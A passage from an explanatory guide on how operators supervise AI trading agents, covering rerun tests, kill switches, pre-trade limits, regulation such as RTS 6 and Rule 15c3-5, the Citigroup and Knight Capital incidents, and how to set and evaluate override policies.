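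Barton and colleagues also found that the choices that varied between runs performed no worse than the ones that didn't. Instability is therefore a reason to give little weight to a single order or its explanation, but it doesn't prove the agent is faulty. Disagreement between models doesn't prove a fault either, since *TrustTrade* (2026) found that different agents often made different trades in identical market conditions.

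A change in how consistently the agent repeats its decisions is much stronger evidence of a fault. Suppose the operator reruns the agent on the same 50 old decisions every week. If it usually matches its original choice in 45 of them and then matches only 30, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. The company that supplies the model may have updated it, or someone may have edited the instructions. The operator can discover the change in an afternoon, before it affects her returns.

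The operator should use saved data for this test. *Herculean* (2026) points out that the same agent can retrieve different evidence each time it runs, so an agent that searches for fresh news may decide differently even if the model hasn't changed.

Rerunning a decision can also test a suspected cause. If the operator thinks the agent is buying a bank's shares because its data feed missed a share split, she can correct the price and run the decision another 20 times. If the agent bought in 19 of the first 20 runs but buys in only two of the new ones, the wrong price was causing it to buy, even if its written explanation gave another reason.

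### Retuning or correcting

Once the operator has found a problem, she has to decide what to change. CFA Institute's *Did the Manager Change the Model or Just the Settings?* (2026), an opinion piece on the institute's blog, distinguishes retuning a model's settings from correcting its assumptions. Its author read dozens of letters in which managers explained their drawdowns to investors. Nearly all the improvements they announced were new settings, such as a shorter period of past prices or a lower risk target. Performance often recovered, but 18 months later there was another drawdown and a similar letter.

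Suppose an agent keeps losing money on bank shares. Retuning it by lowering the cap on each holding from 5% to 2% limits the losses, but the agent will still choose the same banks. If it chooses them because it values their loans at the amount stated in their accounts, the operator can correct this by giving it data on missed loan payments, or can exclude banks altogether.

Retuning can look successful by luck. If an operator tries 20 settings with no real edge on four years of prices, and their results are independent, the best will still show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.9. The effect is usually smaller because similar settings produce similar results, but the operator should still expect the best setting to do worse in later trading than it did in the test.

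Changing the model's structure can fail in the same way. CFA Institute's *The Question That Exposes Weak Quant Models* (2026) describes managers who added a measure of company quality to a strategy of buying cheap shares. The historical tests improved, but a year later the new version was behind the old one. According to the post, quality was partly a result of the same forces that drove returns, so including it distorted the model. In another example it cites, adding the wrong variable changed a weight from +0.08 to −0.04, even though the model fit past data better.

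A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a losing year about once every six years, so a manager who investigates a loss, finds no fault and changes nothing may be right. According to the 2026 posts, it is a bad sign if a manager defends a model as correct after a failure, but that is too strict when the failure is only a loss. If the operator does find a wrong assumption, she should write down what the corrected agent will do differently and then test that prediction on new prices.

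## What lets a human intervene in time?

An operator can stop a trading agent in time only if she can notice the problem, decide and act before its losses grow too large. When she has hours, the agent can wait for her approval. When she has minutes, she needs an alert and a way to halt it. When she has less than a second, only limits she set beforehand will help.

Suppose a fault makes an agent buy and resell $5,000 of the same share over and over, losing $10 each time. The operator takes five minutes to notice, ten to decide that something is wrong and one to stop the agent. If the agent does this every ten seconds, she loses $960 before it stops. If it does this every second, she loses $9,600. At 100 times a second, her $100,000 account is empty in under two minutes, before she notices the fault.

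| Control | What triggers it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | An order or rule change of a kind the operator chose | That order or change, until she answers | Existing positions, and price moves while she decides |
| Drawdown breaker | The account falls a set percentage below its peak | New orders, or the agent's freedom to trade without approval | Existing positions, and the loss so far |
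| Kill switch | The operator's decision or an automatic alarm | Open orders and new ones | Existing positions, perhaps without their hedges |
| Withdrawn credentials | The operator or broker cancels the agent's login | The agent's access to the account | Existing positions, and orders already at the exchange |
| Order-rate limit | Too many orders in a set time | Further orders | A few large mistakes |
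| Pre-trade limit | An order above a set size, price or total exposure | That order, before it reaches the market | Bad orders below the limit |

### When there are hours

An approval gate works well for decisions that can wait, such as monthly portfolio changes. Its main weakness is that the market keeps moving while a trade awaits approval.

Suppose the agent proposes buying a bank's shares at $50 and the operator approves three hours later. A maximum price of $50.50 keeps her from overpaying if the shares have risen to $52. But if they have fallen to $45 because the bank's auditor resigned, the order will go through as soon as she approves it. The order is therefore most likely to go through when the news is bad. She also needs a minimum price, or a rule that the agent must make a new proposal once the price has moved.

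The human approver also has to decide what happens to an order if she doesn't answer, since one decision at AllPath took more than three days over a weekend. If the order is cancelled, a sale that would have limited a loss may never happen. If it goes through, the approval gate has only delayed it.

Approval gates also become impractical as the number of orders grows. At three minutes each, checking 400 orders would take 20 hours.

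The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, holds that human approval does not exempt firms from the rules on algorithmic trading, though some firms argue that it does. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a trade is algorithmic if a computer chose the order's timing, price or quantity, even if a trader authorised it. An algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade. The briefing isn't binding, but it sets out for national regulators how ESMA interprets the law.

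### When there are minutes

An operator with only minutes to act can't examine each order, but she can still stop the agent once she learns that something is wrong. A drawdown breaker can trip even if she doesn't notice.

If an account peaked at $110,000, a breaker set at 10% below the peak triggers at $99,000. It may then halt the agent, as Coinbase's auto-stop does, or make it ask for approval. The breaker works even if no one knows the cause of the loss. But prices can jump past the trigger. If the account closes at $100,000 and opens the next morning at $92,000, it is already $7,000 below the trigger when the breaker acts.

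A drawdown breaker can also miss a serious fault. If the agent mistakenly puts $80,000 into one bank at a fair price, the account hasn't lost anything yet, so there is no drawdown. An alert that compares the agent's positions with its limits would catch the mistake immediately.

A kill switch cancels the agent's open orders and blocks new ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers the first function by requiring investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any exchange. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel every order to stop one faulty agent.

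Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm's kill switch can be a combination of switches and procedures, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all orders at once. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures, because a large firm that suddenly withdraws its orders can disrupt the market.

A kill switch needs to block new orders as well as cancel existing ones, because otherwise the agent can replace them a moment later. It should work even if the agent's software has frozen. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have their own kill function, which a member can ask them to use when it can't delete its own orders. A private investor would have to use her broker's app or telephone line instead.

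The operator can also withdraw the agent's credentials, the password or digital key that lets it into the account. This works even if the agent ignores her instructions. But orders already at the exchange may still go through, and the agent can no longer cancel them, so she should cancel them first or make sure she has a separate login.

Brokers can cut off an agent too. RTS 6, a set of European Commission rules, requires firms that let clients trade directly through their systems to monitor those clients' orders and be able to block or cancel them automatically, whatever controls the clients have themselves. When a firm rents an agent from another company, ESMA says the contract should let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent or help.

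### When there are milliseconds

No human can review an order in a millisecond, but a computer can compare it with a limit. Suppose the operator of the $100,000 account sets four:

- no single order above $6,000
- no more than $10,000 of purchases of any one share in a day
- no price more than 3% from the latest trade
- no more than 30 orders in ten minutes

If a misplaced decimal point turns a $5,000 order into a $50,000 one, the first limit rejects it. If the agent keeps repeating a correct $5,000 order, each copy passes the first limit, but the second limit rejects the third copy. If the repeated orders are for many different shares, the order-rate limit stops them after 30, by which time the agent could have tried to spend $150,000.

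The price limit needs its own source of prices. If it uses the same frozen data feed as the agent, it will compare one wrong price with another and let the order through.

RTS 6 requires firms to set limits on an algorithm before they deploy it. These limits cover the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. ESMA lists further checks on orders as they leave the firm, including caps on the number of messages and on how often a strategy can repeat. ESMA also expects firms to test the limits, since a mistyped limit may never trigger.

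Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has applied to brokers since July 2011. It requires controls that prevent orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). According to the SEC's release adopting the rule (govinfo), brokers must also block orders that appear to be mistakes, restrict their trading systems to authorised people and keep direct and exclusive control of the limits.

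These thresholds exist mainly to limit the broker's own exposure. A customer who trades with cash can lose all of it without costing the broker anything, so the broker's limits may not stop an agent from putting a whole account into one company's stock. The customer needs her own limits, preferably ones the broker enforces. If she only writes "never spend more than $5,000" in a language model's instructions, the limit depends on the model following them.

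Limits can also become outdated. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds among the faults its examiners have found and stresses that firms should return temporarily raised limits to their old values. A firm that raises a limit during a volatile month and forgets to lower it has less protection in every later month.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

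An error at Citigroup in London shows the difference between a soft warning, which a trader can dismiss, and a hard block, which she can't. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth about $7,655, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

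The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank, describes what happened to the order:

| What happened | Value stopped | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two hard blocks rejected part of the basket | $248bn | $196bn |
| The trader overrode the soft warnings and clicked "OK" on a final confirmation | Nothing | $196bn |
| The trading system blocked seven orders | $7bn | $189bn |
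| Automatic controls suspended 242 orders during trading | $163bn | About $26bn |
| The trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes | All unsold shares | $1.4bn already sold |

The pop-up contained 711 messages, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. Reading every message, at two seconds each, would have taken nearly 24 minutes. The pop-up also mixed warnings that the trader could override with notices of blocks that could not be overridden.

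A shorter warning might not have stopped the trader, who clicked "OK" on a final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion. ESMA now recommends that traders take an active step to dismiss a soft warning, such as retyping the order's details. At Citigroup, retyping would have helped only if the system had asked for the value of the basket, because a trader asked for the number of units might have typed 58 million again.

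The hard blocks stopped far more, but one was too loose. It allowed an order of up to $2 billion in each stock, and the average order in the basket was $1.27 billion. A basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without breaking that limit. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had no such block. The bank had also loosened another important control during the volatile markets of early 2020 and never checked whether the new level still made sense.

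Human monitoring did little to stop the error. Eight minutes before it happened, the Citigroup team that monitored the bank's own orders handed the job to another desk because of staff leave. That desk didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of them, and the team sent its first email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. During the sale, Citigroup staff checked newswires to find out why the market was falling.

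The trader had time to cancel partly because the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. It had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion after 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9 million.

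ESMA's 2026 briefing grew out of a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, which involved orders from Citigroup. The briefing says firms must have hard blocks and should have soft ones. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit. The trader also shouldn't be able to get round it by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Repeated soft warnings should alert the staff who monitor trading, so that the person who made a mistake isn't the only one deciding whether to ignore the warnings.

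### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty algorithm in the order router of Knight Capital, an American broker, turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm had no adequate automatic limit to stop it, and lost more than $460 million.

This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

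The router, called SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it when all the shares in an order had been traded. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the new orders reached that server, they switched on Power Peg, which kept trading because it could no longer tell that an order was complete.

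Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the disaster. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight also had several controls that might have limited the damage:

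| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customer orders | They came before SMARS, and the fault was inside it |
| A limit on prices more than 9.5% from the best quote | It didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, including these 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades | Nothing connected it to the system that sent orders |
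| A screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

The $2 million limit might have been the most valuable of these. Knight ended up with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At a steady rate, those positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they broke their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

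Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly. Orders reaching those servers then switched on Power Peg there too.

The new code was an obvious suspect, but the team could have disconnected the router to stop the losses before identifying the cause. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Disconnecting would have interrupted customers' trading, since SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in American shares, but the loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Suppose a ten-minute halt would have cost Knight $1 million in business and, if the fault was real, saved $100 million. The halt would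 then have been worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above about 1%.

Knight had missed a chance to find these weaknesses ten months earlier. In October 2011, one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could fail in similar ways.

Rule 15c3-5 was in force before both incidents. Knight had reviewed its controls, mostly by listing them and checking that each worked as intended, and decided that they complied. It hadn't asked what would happen if SMARS itself failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

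Later European rules address several of Knight's mistakes. Under RTS 6, a person chosen by senior management must review any important change before it goes live. ESMA's briefing says firms should add up the small orders an algorithm sends and compare the total with the original order, so that an algorithm caught in a loop can't keep trading. This check would have been the most direct protection against Power Peg, which made an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order.

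### Why stopping the agent may not stop the loss

When Knight stopped sending orders, it owned $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had shorted $3.15 billion in 74 others. The two sides nearly balanced, so a 1% fall in all shares would have cost it only about $3.5 million. The greater danger was that Knight had moved the prices itself and would lose on both sides if they returned to normal. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Its final loss was about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion.

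A halt can also leave a smaller account with risks that were not part of its agent's plan. Suppose an agent plans to buy $20,000 of one bank's shares and short $20,000 of another's, as a market-neutral fund might. The operator presses the kill switch after the agent has made the full purchase but shorted only $5,000. If both stocks then fall by 8%, she loses $1,200, whereas she would have lost nothing if the agent had completed both trades.

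The kill switch may also cancel orders that protect the operator from larger losses. For example, the agent might buy a share at $50 and leave an order with the broker to sell it if the price falls to $45. If the kill switch cancels that order along with the other unexecuted ones, the share won't be sold at $45 unless the operator sells it herself.

Closing every position removes these risks, but a rushed sale can be expensive. Suppose she holds $1 million of shares in a small company. Selling them all in ten minutes would push the price down and lower her average sale price by 4%, a loss of $40,000. Spreading the sale over two days would cost only 1%, or $10,000. But if the share price usually moves by 3% a day, those moves would typically raise or lower her proceeds by about $24,000 during the slower sale. The slower sale is cheaper on average, but she may not be able to take that risk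 if she has borrowed money and her lender could force a sale tomorrow.

A rushed sale is worst when others are selling the same shares, as quantitative funds found in August 2007. It is also dangerous if the agent's records are wrong. A command to sell every share in the records leaves some unsold if they show too few, and could create a short position if they show too many. The operator should therefore use the broker's records when she closes all the positions in an account.

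### Does the EU AI Act require a human overseer?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading isn't currently on the high-risk list, which is reviewed annually. A trading system that deals directly with people may have to tell them that they are using AI, which is a much lighter duty.

RTS 6 requires European trading firms to have humans supervise their algorithms, whether or not the algorithms use AI. ESMA explains that both the trader in charge and an independent risk-control team must monitor the algorithm in real time. The head of the trader's own desk doesn't count as independent. The IT department doesn't either, because it may lack the authority and tools to challenge a trader. At Knight, the technology team was left to deal with the emergency largely on its own.

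IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, published guidance on supervising AI in May 2026. The guidance covers AI agents as well as older forms of machine learning, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). It offers regulators ways to examine firms' AI systems but doesn't create new duties. In *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, the software company ipushpull says it expects the guidance's terms to appear in national rules within a year or two, though the company sells to the firms such rules would affect.

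IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) also reports that only a few of the regulators it surveyed had real-time monitoring tools, so most could investigate a failed kill switch only after the losses. Because RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5 place their duties on firms and brokers, a private investor has to find out for herself which controls her broker provides and whether they work.

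### Can a human approve every action?

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that human approval can keep up with AI agents. In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". She argued that existing rules weren't written with autonomous agents in mind and may need better ways to govern them and hold people accountable.

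Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second, far more than anyone could check. That is a reason not to require human approval for every action, but people can still choose the limits, approve changes to a strategy and decide when to restart an agent after a halt.

Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly. Her main concern about trading was that many agents might react to the same event in the same way and worsen a market fall. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features of agents encourage this.

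That work could also examine whether markets need safeguards such as circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market. Breeden asked this without proposing a design or date. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that a committee of MPs had already criticised the Bank's "wait-and-see approach" to AI in January, and that the Bank and the FCA agreed in April to take steps in response.

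A market-wide pause could help where controls at single firms would make things worse, as when many funds cut the same positions in August 2007. A pause stops the selling, but it also keeps out investors who would buy because they think prices have fallen too far, and an operator who has placed only half of a hedge can't place the rest.

Officials would also struggle to decide when to use it. In May 2022, European shares fell by 4% in five minutes while Citigroup itself was still looking for the cause, and a regulator would have known even less. The trigger would probably have to be automatic, such as a price move of a certain size. People could then use the pause to find the cause and decide when to resume trading.

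## How should an operator set and test an override policy?

Before an operator first disagrees with her agent, she should decide when she may override it. She should then keep a record of what the agent would have earned without her overrides. She may need years of records to tell whether the overrides help, so the policy should also limit how much money they can lose in the meantime.

### Rules written in advance

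Banks already have override policies for the models that grade borrowers. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), the EU's bank capital rules, requires a bank to document when a person may override a model's inputs or outputs and who may approve the override. The bank must also record each override and analyse how the loans turned out for each staff member who made overrides. American supervisors ask for less, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is not enforceable and doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

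A policy for the $100,000 account from the running example might look like this:

| Reason | Who may act | What they may do | When the agent regains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected malfunction | Anyone with access | Halt the agent | Someone has fixed the fault and restarts it |
| Private information | The operator | Refuse or shrink orders for that company's shares | After five trading days, or once the agent has the news |
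| The operator's own needs, such as a house deposit | The operator | Hold back the cash she needs | She has spent the money |
| An opinion about the market | The operator | Refuse two orders a month | After a week |

A halt for a malfunction should last until a person ends it, because a timer could restart a faulty agent. AllPath's drawdown breaker works this way, according to Zhang. An override based on an opinion should end automatically unless the operator gives a new reason to renew it. Otherwise, a cap she lowered because of one bank could still be shrinking every position years later.

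### What different restrictions cost

The strictest policy allows overrides only for malfunctions. It stops the operator from second-guessing ordinary trades, but it also prevents her from acting when the bank's auditor resigns. She may be tempted to call any trade she dislikes a malfunction, so the policy should list the signs of a malfunction, such as a mismatch with the broker's records.

A policy that allows only overrides that reduce risk keeps the operator from adding her own favourites to the account. She can still do badly by holding too much cash in a rising market, as many of Greenblatt's clients did. She also has to measure risk across the whole account. If the agent owns one bank's shares and wants to short another's as a hedge, refusing the short sale leaves the account riskier than allowing it.

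A cap on the number or size of overrides makes an operator save them for her strongest objections. In *Input and Output Overrides*, the United Arab Emirates' central bank requires limits on both, and requires banks to recalibrate or replace a model if they override it often and by large amounts. Frequent overrides of a trading agent could just as easily mean that the operator is too nervous. She can also reach the cap just before she receives important news, so halts for malfunctions shouldn't count towards it.

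Requiring a second person to agree can prevent many impulsive vetoes. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, the operator correctly vetoed 18 and wrongly vetoed 98. If an equally perceptive colleague also judged each order independently, and a veto required both to agree, about 16 correct vetoes and 10 mistaken ones would remain. If each correct veto prevents a $100 loss, the pair would gain about $1,400, whereas the operator alone would lose $160.

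The benefit would be smaller in practice because colleagues who read the same news make many of the same mistakes. Waiting for consent also takes time, so nobody should need it to halt a faulty agent. Requiring consent is more useful when someone wants to loosen a limit. European trading firms already need a check by risk managers and a designated person's authorisation before sending an order that their own controls have blocked.

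A private investor with no colleague to ask could wait until the next morning before confirming an override that isn't urgent.

### Why changes to settings count as overrides

A case at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades using models, shows why an override log should cover settings as well as orders. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that an employee secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had told the firm that they produced unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them mostly copy other models. The SEC says he received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result.

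The changes allegedly led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and at frequencies it did not intend, and cost some clients at least $165 million. A log of vetoed and resized orders would not have shown the changes, because the resulting trades would have looked like ordinary model output.

In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced that Two Sigma had repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and would pay $90 million in penalties. Employees had recognised weaknesses in some of its models by March 2019, but the firm failed to address them reasonably. The penalties also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. Two Sigma's two advisory firms agreed to pay $45 million each without admitting or denying the findings (InvestmentNews, *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*).

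The employee faces a separate case as well as criminal charges. When the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly made more changes to hide the earlier ones, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

The software has to record every change automatically, in a form that the person making it can't edit, because someone who wants to hide a change won't write it in a log. Each morning, a firm can also compare its agent's current settings with the last approved version. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) describes guidelines for European banks that already treat changes to a model's inputs as overrides.

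### From the log to a profit or loss

For each override, the operator should save the agent's order, its price and the data behind it. She should also write down her reason and the date she will judge the result. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, written for lenders, recommends giving every override a reason code and avoiding vague ones such as "general". Specific codes would let her compare, for example, vetoes based on company news with those based on a fear of falling markets.

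Suppose the agent wants to buy 100 shares of the bank at $50 and the operator refuses because of the bank's property loans. She decides to judge the veto after 20 trading days. The agent must keep $15,000 of the account in cash, so it can spend only $5,000. The day after the veto, it spends that $5,000 on an insurer's shares, which it could not have afforded if it had bought the bank's shares.

| | Without the veto | With the veto |
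|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 100 bank shares at $50 | 50 insurer shares at $100 |
| Trading cost | $5 | $5 |
| Share price on the judging date | $47 | $96 |
| Profit or loss | −$305 | −$205 |

The veto saved the operator $100. She might think it saved $300, because the bank's shares fell by $3, but the agent lost $200 on the insurer instead. If the insurer's shares had fallen to $93, the veto would have cost her $50 even though she was right about the bank.

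She can find these later effects by running a simulated copy of the agent without the override. The simulation should start with the real account's holdings and include realistic trading costs. If she lowers a cap, the copy keeps the old one, and if she halts the agent, the copy keeps trading.

One copy of a rule-based agent can run for years, but language-model agents are harder to compare because two copies of the same agent can drift apart by chance. Averaging the results of 20 copies gives a better estimate of what the agent would usually have earned, but chance still affects the real account's results. It helps to start new copies at each override and compare them with the real account over a short, fixed period.

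The operator also needs to record the times she disagreed but let the agent go ahead. Suppose she doubts 100 purchases in a year and vetoes 20 of them, 12 of which would have lost money. If 48 of the 80 she let through also lost money, the rate is 60% in both groups, so she was no better than chance at choosing which doubts to act on. She would miss this if she recorded only her vetoes, because most of them avoided a loss.

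Her doubts may still have been useful. If only 45% of the purchases she didn't doubt lost money, she could tell which purchases were riskier and perhaps should have vetoed more of them. If the purchases she didn't doubt also lost money 60% of the time, her vetoes may have looked good only because the market was falling.

### How long a verdict takes

Suppose an override succeeds if it leaves the account better off after costs. The operator wants to know whether her success rate, p, is above 50%. She accepts a 5% chance of seeing skill where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists. The number of overrides she needs is about

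n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True success rate | Overrides needed | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1,700 | 33 years |
| 55% | 620 | 12 years |
| 60% | 150 | 3 years |
| 70% | 37 | 9 months |

Testing for 53% requires more than the 1,100 disagreements mentioned earlier, because a sample of that size would miss a real difference about half the time.

The operator can test bold claims about her accuracy much sooner than modest ones. If she believes she is right 70% of the time when she has private information, 37 such overrides are enough for a fair test. Even that would take about three years if she has such information only once a month.

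A success rate also counts a $10 mistake the same as a $1,000 one. To test whether overrides make money, she needs about 6.2 × (s/m)² of them, where m is the average gain per override and s is the standard deviation of the gains. If m is $20 and s is $200, she again needs about 620. If a few large results raise s to $500, she needs about 3,900.

These calculations assume that each override is a separate judgement, so vetoes based on the same opinion, like AllPath's two on chipmakers, should count as roughly one.

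### What to do in the meantime

A firm can learn faster by pooling its desks' records. Twelve desks that each make one override a week would reach 620 overrides in about a year. If the results of overrides made in the same week have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the desks react to the same news, the firm would need more than three years to collect as much information as 620 independent overrides would give.

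The pooled record shows whether the firm's overrides help on average, but not whether a particular operator is good at them. Suppose the firm's operators are right in 52% of overrides on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in their true ability. One of them has been right in 60% of 50 overrides. Because her record is so short, it should get only about 15% of the weight, so the best estimate of her ability is about 53%. This calculation resembles Bates–Granger weighting of two forecasts.

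A firm can also have a computer randomly decline some low-stakes overrides after the operator has logged them, so that the agent's orders go through and the firm sees what happens. Similarly, FICO suggests that lenders whose staff often reject applicants with good credit scores approve a small portion of those applicants anyway and see whether they repay. The car-parts retailer ran a larger test by ignoring its buyers' overrides in randomly chosen stores.

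Lenders need such tests more than traders do, because they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A trading operator can look up the later price of shares she refused to buy, but she can't be sure what price she would have paid for them. If the simulation uses a purchase price of $50 and similar real orders fill at $50.10, it overstates the agent's profit by $10 on every 100 shares, which is half the value of a veto that saves $20 on average.

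Randomly declining overrides costs little if the firm limits which ones can be declined. Declining one in four of 52 overrides a year would cost about $260 if each declined override would have gained $20. The computer should never decline a halt for a suspected malfunction or an override that could prevent a large loss.

A private investor with one account can't pool her results, so she should limit how much her opinion-based overrides can cost. If she refuses two ordinary orders a month and each would have earned $20 on average, her vetoes cost $480 a year. Once they have cost $2,000 in total, she could stop making them until her next annual review. If her vetoes neither helped nor harmed on average, and each typically gained or lost $200, the chance of bad luck triggering this rule in the first year would be less than 5%.

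### Reviewing patterns instead of single trades

An operator can review the agent's behaviour long before she has enough results to judge her overrides. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece on the institute's blog, advises firms to "shift oversight from trades to trajectories". It says an investment committee should regularly examine how often an agent operates near its limits, where people have overridden it and how its behaviour changes with the market.

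The post describes a portfolio that gradually becomes too concentrated even though no single trade breaks a limit. For example, an agent with a 5% cap on each company could put 4% of the account into each of ten banks. Every order would pass, but 40% of the account would depend on one industry.

Changes in behaviour can also show up sooner than changes in profit. Suppose an agent sends 400 orders a month, and 20 of them are usually close to the maximum size. If that number rises to 40 and the orders are largely independent, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The operator can investigate after one month instead of waiting for a change in the account's returns.

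The post doesn't test its advice, and it makes a mistake about Two Sigma. It says the researcher changed models for nearly four years, but the SEC alleges less than two. The firm left the known weaknesses unfixed for longer, which may explain the mistake.

Before treating a drop in overrides as a sign that an agent has improved, the operator should check whether the firm has loosened the agent's limits. Looser limits reduce the number of overrides even if the agent is no better.
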